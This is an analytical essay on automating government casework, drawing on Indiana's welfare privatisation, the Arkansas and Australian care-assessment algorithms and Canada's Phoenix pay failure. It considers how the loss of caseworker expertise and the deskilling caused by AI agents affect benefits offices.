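In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels described Indiana's welfare system as full of errors, fraud and waste. That December the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to help run three programmes: SNAP (food aid), TANF (cash aid for poor families with children) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes). Wu and Meyer (2023) describe the change in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, drawing on court papers and a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, though the state still made the final decision on who was eligible.

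Under the old system, each local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Under the new one, people applied online or by phone, sent in their papers for scanning and spoke to a different operator each time they called. Caseworkers took their next task from a computerised queue. *Want to Cut Welfare?*, Eubanks's article in The Nation, quotes Fred Gilbert, a caseworker for more than 30 years: "We became slaves to the task system." Eubanks adds that staff no longer had authority to act on their own to help a client prove eligibility.

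The new system often treated a small mistake as a refusal to cooperate. One unreadable page among dozens could get an application rejected, and the notice did not identify the problem. People also had to resend papers that the state held only as hard copies. So many faxes disappeared at the processing centre in the town of Marion that claimants' advocates called it "the black hole in Marion". The state's later lawsuit against IBM describes a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She told the call centre, but lost her benefits anyway.

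An ordinary caseworker could have seen that this woman was not refusing to cooperate, but under the queue system it was nobody's job to notice. In the invented example of the hotel cook, Marta's caseworker solved the case because she looked at the wage record, the old flag and the address on the letter together. In Indiana, three people might each have handled one of those items correctly without seeing the other two.

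IBM's performance was so poor that the state stopped the rollout in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Daniels called the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". The system that replaced it returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker. Eubanks argues the failure was predictable because Florida and Texas had already tried almost the same thing. Texas cancelled its two-county trial in 2007, the year Indiana's rollout began.

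### Who lost benefits

The new system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The halt left 33 of the state's 92 counties with the old system, which created a natural experiment. Wu and Meyer compared the 59 automated counties with 31 of the others, leaving out the two most populous. They used records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data.

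Before the rollout, food-aid enrolment had moved in parallel in both groups of counties for 18 years. A recession then pushed up demand, so the study measures how far the automated counties fell behind the rest. If enrolment had risen 20% in the comparison counties and 2% in the automated ones, for example, the estimated loss would be 15%.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect after one year | Effect six years after rollout |
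|---|---|---:|---:|
| SNAP (food aid) | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| TANF (cash aid) | 6 months | −24% | None |
| Medicaid (health insurance) | 12 months | −4% | −2% |

The number of people joining, relative to the population, fell by a similar amount in all three programmes. The programmes differed mainly in how many people dropped out. The share of recipients leaving each month rose by about 1 percentage point for cash aid and 0.7 points for food aid, but hardly at all for Medicaid.

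The losses at entry and at renewal involved different people. Those who joined SNAP in the automated counties were poorer than earlier entrants, with incomes 8.9% lower over the previous three years, so the new process had mostly deterred better-off applicants. But those who left SNAP were also poorer than earlier leavers, by 7.9%, and more often disabled. Wu and Meyer suggest that a difficult process deters both the least needy, who don't think it is worth the trouble, and the neediest, who can't cope with it. The least needy mostly face the process when applying, while the neediest tend to stay on benefits longer and so face it at renewal.

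An average over everyone would have hidden this. People who remained on SNAP were slightly needier than before, so an official who saw only that figure might have thought targeting had improved.

By 2013 or 2014, four years after the contract ended, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties than elsewhere. The gap in the number of people receiving cash aid had closed, probably because strict time limits meant most of the affected families would have left the program by then anyway. This doesn't mean that the families who lost money got it back.

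### Lost help, extra paperwork or bad software

The study cannot isolate how much of the damage came from losing local caseworkers. The call centres, the demand for fresh documents and the faulty software all reached a county at the same time, so the 15% is their combined effect. Wu and Meyer blame all three, and some of their other results offer clues about how much the loss of caseworkers mattered.

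Among families who received all three benefits when the rollout began, the new system reduced cash aid enrolment by 11.5% and food aid enrolment by 4.2% over the next three years, but left Medicaid enrolment almost unchanged. These families had lost their caseworkers for all three benefits. The benefits differed mainly in how often families had to renew them, although hospitals and clinics may also have helped families keep Medicaid. Losing a caseworker seems to have mattered most to people who had a lot of forms to fill in, so it is hard, even in principle, to separate the effect of losing that help from the effect of the paperwork.

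The timing suggests that poor management was also to blame. SNAP enrolment began to recover around the time IBM agreed to a plan of corrections in July 2009, before the state returned decisions to local offices. But people who had wrongly lost food aid were probably also reapplying, so the recovery doesn't prove that the service had improved.

Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are old or disabled, also fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties, even though IBM never handled it. This is the best hint that caseworkers contributed something of their own. Wu and Meyer think people may have stopped hearing about the benefit from caseworkers they met in person. However, they had included it as a check and expected no effect, so the fall could also mean that the automated counties were drifting apart from the others for some unrelated reason, although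 enrolment in Social Security pensions and Medicare showed no such drift.

An AI agent could draw on the whole case file and every earlier call, and answer at any hour. In these respects it would be closer to the old caseworker than to Indiana's call centre. But a department would repeat Indiana's mistakes if it gave each step to a separate agent and told the agents to close any case with a missing page.

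### A formula for home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people on Medicaid with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to award. In January 2016 the state began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people by their answers to a set list of questions and gives each group a fixed number of hours. About 8,000 people were in the programme, according to the Associated Press.

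A group of severely disabled people sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers only the plaintiffs, who had probably lost more than most. In November 2017 the court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

The litigation also exposed errors. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in March 2018 that the software company had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but a nurse deciding the hours herself would hardly have concluded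 that he needed less help.

In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula because it had not given the public proper notice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says its notice had failed to mention the nature and significance of the change. Griffen did not find that the formula was inaccurate or that nurses decided better. The department could therefore fix the problem quickly, and an emergency rule won approval the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for continuing to use the formula, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

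Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment either. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By 2019 the state was using another algorithmic assessment tool, and people sued over that too, KHOZ reported. In 2023 the department agreed to change its procedures and pay $460,000 to settle a suit over later cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

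### Australian assessors who must accept the result

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for care that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor visits or phones and enters the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of funding, or none, based on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and whether anything complicates the case. The government says the algorithm is a set of rules and not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site.

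Press reports that assessors cannot override the tool are mostly correct. Guidance from May 2025 allowed them to adjust the result, but they had lost that power by the time the programme started on 1 November. In talking points from that time, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials told the department's contracted assessment organisations that assessors must accept the result for ongoing care at home. Assessors may still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any outside these exceptions with the organisations.

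HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reported that aged care minister Sam Rae told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it. At a Senate hearing in April, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who signs the decision served if that person could not change it. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Julia Atkinson of the department replied that the official checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On this view, making the decision means running the algorithm and confirming that the answers describe the person accurately.

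Atkinson also acknowledged that the algorithm does not use what assessors write in the free-text boxes. An assessor can record something there that no question covered, and the notes help shape the person's care plan, but they do not affect the funding. The Danish job centre lost such knowledge because caseworkers kept it out of the files, whereas here the formula does not use it even when it is written down.

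The department defends the tool's accuracy by citing the more than 22,000 assessments behind it, which came from a 2023 trial. The released papers include an outside review of the trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. Their remit did not cover whether the tool could work without a human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their opinion.

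It is still unclear how often the tool assigns the wrong level. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies show how well its assessments predict which services people use or how they fare. By the April hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for review and completed 181, 24 of which changed the decision. As with the Michigan appeals, that share is not the tool's overall error rate.

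The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had cleared Robodebt in 2017, but its report of 26 October 2026 was much more critical. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining and auditing automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman wants the law to let officials substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were right.

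As of early December 2026, assessors still have no such power. Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill in June to restore it. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reported that a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law in late November. The government prefers a narrower change. In July it announced that clinical staff would be able to escalate complex cases to the department, according to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool should report in the first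 half of that year.

### The case for treating everyone alike

Australian officials have a serious argument for the ban. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs got very different amounts of care, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put 20% to 25% of people on the highest of four levels, but in some parts of the country they put as many as 60% there. Differences in health probably don't explain all of that gap. Asylum judges and disability examiners have disagreed just as widely over similar cases.

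When the budget is limited, an assessor who gives one client more than he needs may keep someone else waiting. In their petition, campaigners against the tool cite a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed. They offer this as a reason to trust assessors, but it is at least as good a reason to share out the money carefully. Pugh added that people had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds under the old system, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed, though some may have been unable to find a carer.

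In Indiana, officials worried that close relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud. One caseworker had conspired with members of a church to steal $62,000 in benefits. Eubanks, a critic of the new system, recalls a worse abuse of caseworkers' discretion. Until the 1960s, white caseworkers in the United States used vague rules about "suitable" homes to keep Black families off welfare. Wu and Meyer also found that overpayments of food aid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who lost benefits were probably not entitled to them.

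Indiana's old system was not as bad as Daniels claimed. Its error rates for food aid in 2007 were slightly above the national average and lower than in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. The change probably did not save money, since Eubanks put the state's losses at more than $500 million.

A formula gives the same result for the same answers, which is fair only if the answers include everything that matters. Two Australians with identical scores may have different needs that appear only in the assessors' notes, much as people with identical tax records under Robodebt could in fact owe different amounts. Assessors can also record the same condition differently. According to Lecher, lawyers in Arkansas found people whose scores varied widely from one assessment to the next even though their condition had not changed.

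An AI agent could help by reading the notes and pointing out cases where they conflict with the score. Someone would still need the power to change the result. If assessors could override the tool but had to give reasons, the department could check a sample of their decisions for favouritism and would also learn where the formula fails. At the April hearing, its officials could not say how often the people who sign the decisions had challenged the algorithm's result.

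## How an office loses its knowledge after staff leave

Indiana ended its contract with IBM and returned decisions to local offices. Canada had more trouble reversing course when its new federal pay system began paying public servants the wrong amounts in 2016, because the government had already cut the jobs of most of the people who had worked with the old system. Canada made those cuts deliberately and lost its experts within a few years. An office that brings in AI agents and stops training people will lose its experts more slowly, and there may be no single day when something visibly goes wrong.

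### The work behind the "giant calculator"

Until 2012, each federal department in Canada had its own pay advisers, about 2,000 in all. They processed pay, advised employees and corrected errors, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). They had to do many steps themselves because the 40-year-old computer system did not handle them. When an employee took parental leave, worked overtime or stood in for her boss, an adviser had to make sure her pay reflected the change. More than 80,000 pay rules applied, most of them from over 105 union agreements.

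The government had good reasons to replace this system. The department in charge of pay had described it as close to collapse, and advisers were leaving at an above-average rate. According to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018), the department also warned in 2007 that its pay and pension systems relied on "the expertise of staff due to retire". So the project that followed was partly an attempt to stop depending on what a few long-serving people knew.

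From May 2012 the department now called Public Services and Procurement Canada moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts in those departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. It also introduced Phoenix, a commercial software product that IBM customised, which was meant to automate much of the manual work. The government expected to save C$70 million a year. Another 55 departments switched to Phoenix but kept their own advisers, about 800 people.

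Some accounts give a lower figure for the cuts. The Senate committee counted about 650 posts, and a senior official told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that the government had eliminated 700, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. These are probably net figures. Subtracting all 550 new posts from 1,200 gives 650, and subtracting only the 460 new advisers gives 740, which would explain the "700", though none of the sources states this. The full 1,200 is the better guide to how much knowledge was at risk. Jean Goulet of the Auditor General's office told the senators that very few of the 1,200 advisers agreed to move to Miramichi, so the government had to fill many of the 460 posts with people who had little experience.

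Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* comes closest to documenting the knowledge that was lost. The government hired the consultancy in 2017, and its consultants held almost 40 interviews and eight workshops. Most people they consulted admitted that hardly anyone except the advisers had understood how complicated it was to pay staff correctly. Some of the project's executives had dismissed concerns by saying they were merely "replacing a giant calculator". The consultants also heard that decision-makers may have undervalued the advisers' expertise because their posts were junior. Nobody had set up a formal way for the advisers to pass on what they knew before their posts disappeared.

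### The slowdown before the new software

The savings depended on each adviser handling many more employees. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) compares what the department expected with what happened.

| Stage | Employee files per adviser |
|---|---:|
| In the departments, before centralisation | 184 |
| Expected in Miramichi with the old software | 200 |
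| Actual figure in Miramichi, July 2015 | about 150 |
| Expected in Miramichi with Phoenix | 400 |

The Auditor General of Canada attributed the fall from 184 to 150 files per adviser largely to a lack of training and experience. Phoenix could not have caused it, because Miramichi was still using the old software. At 150 files each, the advisers could handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files they had. The executives in charge sent them another 92,000 anyway, still assuming that Phoenix would more than double their output.

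Unfinished requests at the centre rose from about 42,000 in January 2015 to 96,000 a year later, just before Phoenix started, partly because departments were handing over more files. Centralisation had also separated the advisers from the personnel staff who supplied their information, and employees in Miramichi told visiting senators that files often arrived incomplete. Inexperience was therefore not the only possible cause of the slowdown. But the Canadian figures are still unusually good evidence that replacing experienced people causes problems by itself, because the staff changed before the software did. In Michigan and Indiana, the two changed at about the same time.

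### What Phoenix left for people to do

In 2012 IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The approved budget was C$155 million. Rather than ask for more, the department removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of some pay for employees temporarily filling higher positions. The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that advisers needed at the launch. They found 30 missing, and a fifth of the remaining 81 had failed a test that nobody repeated. In June 2015 the department had cancelled a planned pilot in one ministry because the software had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

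Each function missing from Phoenix left more manual work for a smaller and less experienced staff. Phoenix was also built to receive changes as they happened, but departments were used to reporting them afterwards. Requests to pay a new employee, for example, reached the centre an average of 8 to 10 days after the employee started work. Acting pay accounted for about a quarter of the unfinished requests. Phoenix gained the function for retroactive acting pay in March 2017, but 40% of those requests still needed some manual work because there were so many possible situations. An experienced adviser would have seen such exceptions many times.

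New advisers told the auditors that Phoenix often rejected what they entered and that they often did not know why. In 2018 the senators heard that the centre had shortened its general training from 18 months to 12, with four days on Phoenix. They also heard that people trained for simple transactions then had to handle complex ones. Goss Gilroy had been told that a newcomer could need several years to fully understand federal pay.

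About 30% of employees had a pay error in April 2016, and 51% had one a year later. By June 2017 there were 494,500 unfinished requests, five times as many as at the launch. The government owed C$228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, while 59,000 others owed it C$295 million. Phoenix also produced a C$3.5 million pay cheque, which someone caught before it went out.

The Senate committee compared Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, with Statistics Canada. Correctional Service Canada laid off all its pay staff when the work went to Miramichi, and Phoenix paid more than two-thirds of its employees incorrectly. Statistics Canada kept its advisers, and about 20% of its employees had a pay problem. Its officials partly credited the advisers' detailed knowledge of payroll. However, prison officers work shifts that Phoenix was not designed to handle, so their pay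 would have gone wrong more often even if the pay staff had stayed. Keeping advisers did not always prevent problems, since the Auditor General found that two departments that did their own pay work had serious difficulty getting timely and accurate information into Phoenix.

Lost knowledge probably made Phoenix's failure worse, but it was not the main cause. The software had no function for some calculations, and even the best advisers could not have changed that. They could have worked out more of the right answers by hand, though, and their absence probably turned a bad launch into a backlog that lasted for years.

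### Why the government went ahead

IBM's representatives told the senators that in the summer of 2015 the company had pushed for a nine-month delay, to July and August 2016. They said the government's managers refused to go beyond April because the advisers had already received notice. Goss Gilroy confirms that the software deadline was tied to the dismissals. The notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and withdrawing them would have broken an agreement with the unions unless the most senior officials obtained an exception.

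In February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old and new pay systems side by side. Executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Carla Qualtrough, who later became the responsible minister, told senators that the government had no real choice: "We didn't have people to run the system."

IBM and the minister both had reasons to describe events this way. Goulet told the committee that the old system kept running until April for departments that had not yet switched, so a return might have been possible for a while, though his office had not checked. Even by his account, the government had only a few weeks to go back. A department that gives its caseworkers notice before an AI agent has proved reliable would put itself in the same position. It would also be short of the people needed to tell whether the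 agent's decisions were right.

### Ten years of repairs

By 2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 people to fix pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had cut. It expected the repairs to cost C$540 million over three years. A year later the Senate committee put the unplanned spending at about C$2.2 billion.

In March 2025, the pay centre had over 1,800 staff processing transactions for 260,000 employees, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). That is one staff member for about every 144 employees, compared with one for every 184 before the reform, though the comparison is rough because many of today's staff are working through old cases. The original plan had assumed one for every 400. The centre and its advisers cost C$318.4 million in the financial year 2025–26, according to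 the same document.

One of the more successful repairs partly restored the old arrangement. In a pilot, the centre followed its own employees' suggestion and assigned teams of advisers to particular departments instead of particular types of transaction. The backlog in the three participating departments fell by 30%. The pilot had no comparison group, and the teams may have received the better staff. But the employees reasoned, plausibly, that advisers who always dealt with the same department would get to know its peculiar pay problems and its personnel staff.

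The backlog has shrunk but not gone away. On 30 September 2025 it stood at 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 people, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). About two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. Public Services and Procurement Canada reports a lower figure in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), where its dashboard for 24 September 2025 shows about 186,000 late transactions. The auditors included transactions and waiting time that the department leaves out, such as days spent waiting for another department to send a document. By 25 March 2026 the department's count had fallen to 132,000.

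The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, while the auditors found that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. These figures can both be true because employees are paid every fortnight. If 1.6% of payments were wrong and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one in a year. An AI agent with high accuracy per decision could likewise make a mistake affecting many of the people who depend on it for every payment.

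Dayforce, a new pay system, is due to replace Phoenix from 2027, at a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion, not counting what departments will spend on switching. Public Services and Procurement Canada concedes in *Lessons learned and applied to HR and pay transformation* that the government "reduced capacity too early" with Phoenix. It now plans a pilot in three organisations, a comparison of pay from the old and new systems over several pay periods, and a way to return to Phoenix if Dayforce fails. The auditors concluded that the government's management of the project should lead to accurate pay. They also warned that its decision in January 2026 to finish in 2031 instead of 2034 could leave less time for testing and for clearing the backlog.

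Meanwhile, the pay centre is introducing AI. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava' to help clear Phoenix pay* reported in June 2025 that advisers had spent a year training a virtual agent. The agent takes over routine tasks so that advisers can concentrate on old and complex cases. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had reached 9% of its target of automating 160,000 cases by June 2026. Having the agent do routine work is a sensible use of scarce experts in an office with a ten-year backlog, but it raises the problem of where the next experts will come from.

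### A hundred experts and no trainees

Suppose an office has 100 expert caseworkers and 10% of those who remain leave each year. AI agents do the routine work, so the office trains nobody to replace them. It has 90 experts after one year and 81 after two. After *t* years it has 100 × 0.9^*t*, which is about 59 after five years and 35 after ten.

In year ten the office notices its shortage of experts and starts hiring. If training takes five years, the first newcomers qualify in year fifteen, when only 21 of the original experts remain. To be back at 100 by then, the office would need 79 newly qualified people. If trainees also leave at 10% a year, it would have to hire about 135 in year ten, almost four for each expert still there that year to teach them. California's unemployment agency had the same shortage of teachers when it hired 5,000 beginners during the pandemic.

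The result depends heavily on how fast people leave:

| Share leaving each year | Experts left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 77 | 60 | 46 |
| 10% | 59 | 35 | 21 |
| 15% | 44 | 20 | 9 |

These numbers are invented, and real departures are less regular. Many people may retire in the same year, or the office may offer a payment to anyone who leaves. Some jobs may also take less than five years to learn. In the Swedish job centres that Cederlöf and colleagues studied, caseworkers got no better at shortening unemployment after their first two years. If training took two years, 28 of the original experts would still be there when the newcomers qualified.

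Experts also differ in what they know, which a headcount doesn't show. A fact that only one caseworker knows, such as the one about the December bonuses, has a 35% chance of remaining in the office after ten years at the 10% rate. If three people know it, the chance is 72%, and if five do, it is 88%. These figures assume that people leave independently of one another and never tell anyone else what they know. Rare knowledge therefore begins to disappear with the first departures, even though common knowledge can survive quite large cuts. The office may not notice the loss, because the agents keep producing decisions at the usual rate.

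Preventing the decline would be expensive. To keep 100 experts, the office would have to hire about 17 trainees a year so that 10 of them qualified five years later. It would employ around 70 trainees at any time, and a finance ministry that had bought AI agents to save money on salaries would question the expense.

### Why supervising agents does not keep people skilled

People learn the job by handling routine cases. A common proposal would have agents decide those cases, while a smaller group of experts checks the agents' work and handles the exceptions. A beginner who received only the files an agent had escalated would never see an ordinary case and would start with the hardest ones in the office.

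The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the ordinary job did, because something has already gone wrong. But people must use knowledge often to recall it quickly, and they learn to handle unusual situations by acting and seeing the result, neither of which an operator does while mostly watching. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have those skills. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training,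 since their operators get the least practice.

Her point about time pressure fits casework poorly, because a plant operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, whereas a caseworker can usually take a day to look something up or ask a colleague. Her point about learning fits much better. Marta's caseworker recognised the hotel because she had dealt with its flags every February. Someone who had only ever approved an agent's decisions would not have that memory, however much time they had.

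*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), by the economist Enrique Ide, models how beginners acquire skills that are hard to write down by doing entry-level work alongside experts. In the model, automating that work raises output immediately but leaves the next generation less skilled. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower long-run growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. AI assistants that pass expert knowledge to beginners could offset part of the loss, but they could also make beginners less willing to put in the effort to learn the skills themselves.

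Ide's figures describe a whole economy and rest on assumptions, so they can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. The mechanism is still a useful warning for government, perhaps more than for business. A company that has trained nobody can try to hire experts from a competitor. A tax office can recruit accountants, but it can't find people elsewhere who already know its database, its old cases and the habits of local employers.

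### Measured losses of skill

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before it arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so the study suggests that relying on AI can weaken even experts' skills within months. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the clinics carried out many more examinations after the AI arrived, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

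A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. That half did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test taken afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the others. The tasks took about an hour, so the experiment does not show how using AI affects learning over a career.

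The closest example to casework comes from an accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Esko Penttinen and colleagues, describes how the firm's staff relied for years on software that handled the accounts for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. This is only one firm, but the job was office work with written rules, much like handling a pay file.

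Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising that an instrument had failed. If caseworkers are similar, they will lose the habit of questioning wage records long before they forget how to fill in the form.

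All four studies come from outside government, and none involved caseworkers. They all found that people get worse at tasks a machine does for them, or fail to learn them, but they don't show how quickly this would happen in a benefits office or how many wrong decisions would follow.

### Whether oversight can build new expertise

Supporters of agents can reply that supervising them is also a skilled job, and that people will become good at it. Someone who reviews thousands of an agent's decisions may learn what mistakes it tends to make, such as relying too heavily on employers' dates, which earlier caseworkers had no need to know. Some old expertise will also no longer be worth keeping. Advisers in Miramichi have learned many ways around the faults of Phoenix, and nobody will need those workarounds once Dayforce works properly.

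There is evidence that AI can also teach. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company as they gained an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. When the assistant was down, people who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they had apparently learned from it. Shen and Tamkin also found that developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better in the test than those who let it write the code.

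These results suggest that a general decline in skill is avoidable, but the support workers still answered customers themselves and could see whether a reply had solved the problem. A person who approves an agent's benefit decisions may see neither the claimant nor the outcome. She might become expert at spotting badly argued letters without ever learning that the hotel closes in September. The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania probably had an advantage because they had learned to read the raw records before their tool existed.

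Oversight jobs are therefore more likely to build expertise if the people in them also decide some cases from start to finish and learn how those cases turned out. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. In a benefits office, trainees could take a share of the ordinary files, phone the employers and write the decisions before seeing what the agent would have done. This would be slower than letting the agents handle everything and would use up part of the savings. No government appears to have measured how large a share the trainees would need.

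## What AI agents can learn of this knowledge, and what they cannot

An office would need fewer trainees if its AI agents could learn what experienced caseworkers know. An agent could acquire undocumented knowledge by searching manuals and old decisions, learning from case notes and call transcripts, or using system logs that show what staff did. The office could also interview people before they leave and store the corrections that staff make to the agent's work.

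### Searching archives and system logs

Software typically makes an archive searchable by splitting manuals and past decisions into passages and storing a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each passage. When a case arrives, the agent looks for passages with a similar meaning, reads them, and can search again with different wording. It then drafts a decision and cites the passages it used so that a reviewer can check them.

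This works well if somebody wrote the answer down and the agent knows what to look for. In the invented case of Marta, the hotel cook, a search for overlaps between benefit and employment would find the manual's rule about allowing 21 days for payslips. The more useful documents are last year's file, in which a colleague closed the same flag, and the files of other hotel staff. The agent would find these documents only if it searched by employer and privacy rules let it open other people's files. Old decisions can also mislead the agent, because some follow rules that have since changed and others contain codes that staff read in their own way, such as the Danish "2.2", which sometimes meant a missing medical report.

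Casework systems usually log who opened or changed a file and when. Process mining software groups these entries by case and maps the steps each case went through, including steps the manual doesn't mention. Wil van der Aalst and colleagues used it in a 2007 paper to study how a provincial office of the Dutch public works department handled invoices. In California's unemployment agency, such a map might have shown which of the coloured shortcut buttons claims processors used, and for which claims.

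But a log records actions without the reasons for them. In Michigan, the employees' names in Michelle Davison's file could not show whether anyone had used their judgement. A log of Marta's case would show that a caseworker opened the wage record and last year's file, then closed the flag half an hour later. She spent that half hour talking to the hotel's accountant, which the log would not record. An agent that copied only the logged steps would close the flag without calling anyone.

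### Learning from notes and conversations

Case notes and transcripts usually contain more of an expert's reasoning than logs do. Developers can train a model further on these notes and transcripts, which adjusts its internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. They can also show a model many past decisions and ask it to describe what the expert was responding to. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) takes the second approach. It argues that experts' behaviour contains tacit knowledge they struggle to articulate, so a model that learns from their decisions may be able to put it into words.

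An office can check a written description before any agent uses it, but the description can only refer to facts in the record. If a Danish caseworker acted on the smell of alcohol and kept it out of the file, the model might attribute her decisions to something that happens to fit, such as the claimant's postcode.

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the best evidence that further training on conversations can work. It covered 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Members of the same team got it at different times, so the researchers could compare each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who did not have it yet.

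The developers trained the assistant on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and links to internal documents. Workers could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The average gain of 15% meant that workers solved about 0.3 more problems an hour, on a base of two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and people in their first month also improved a great deal. The most skilled fifth did not speed up significantly, solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and had slightly less satisfied customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

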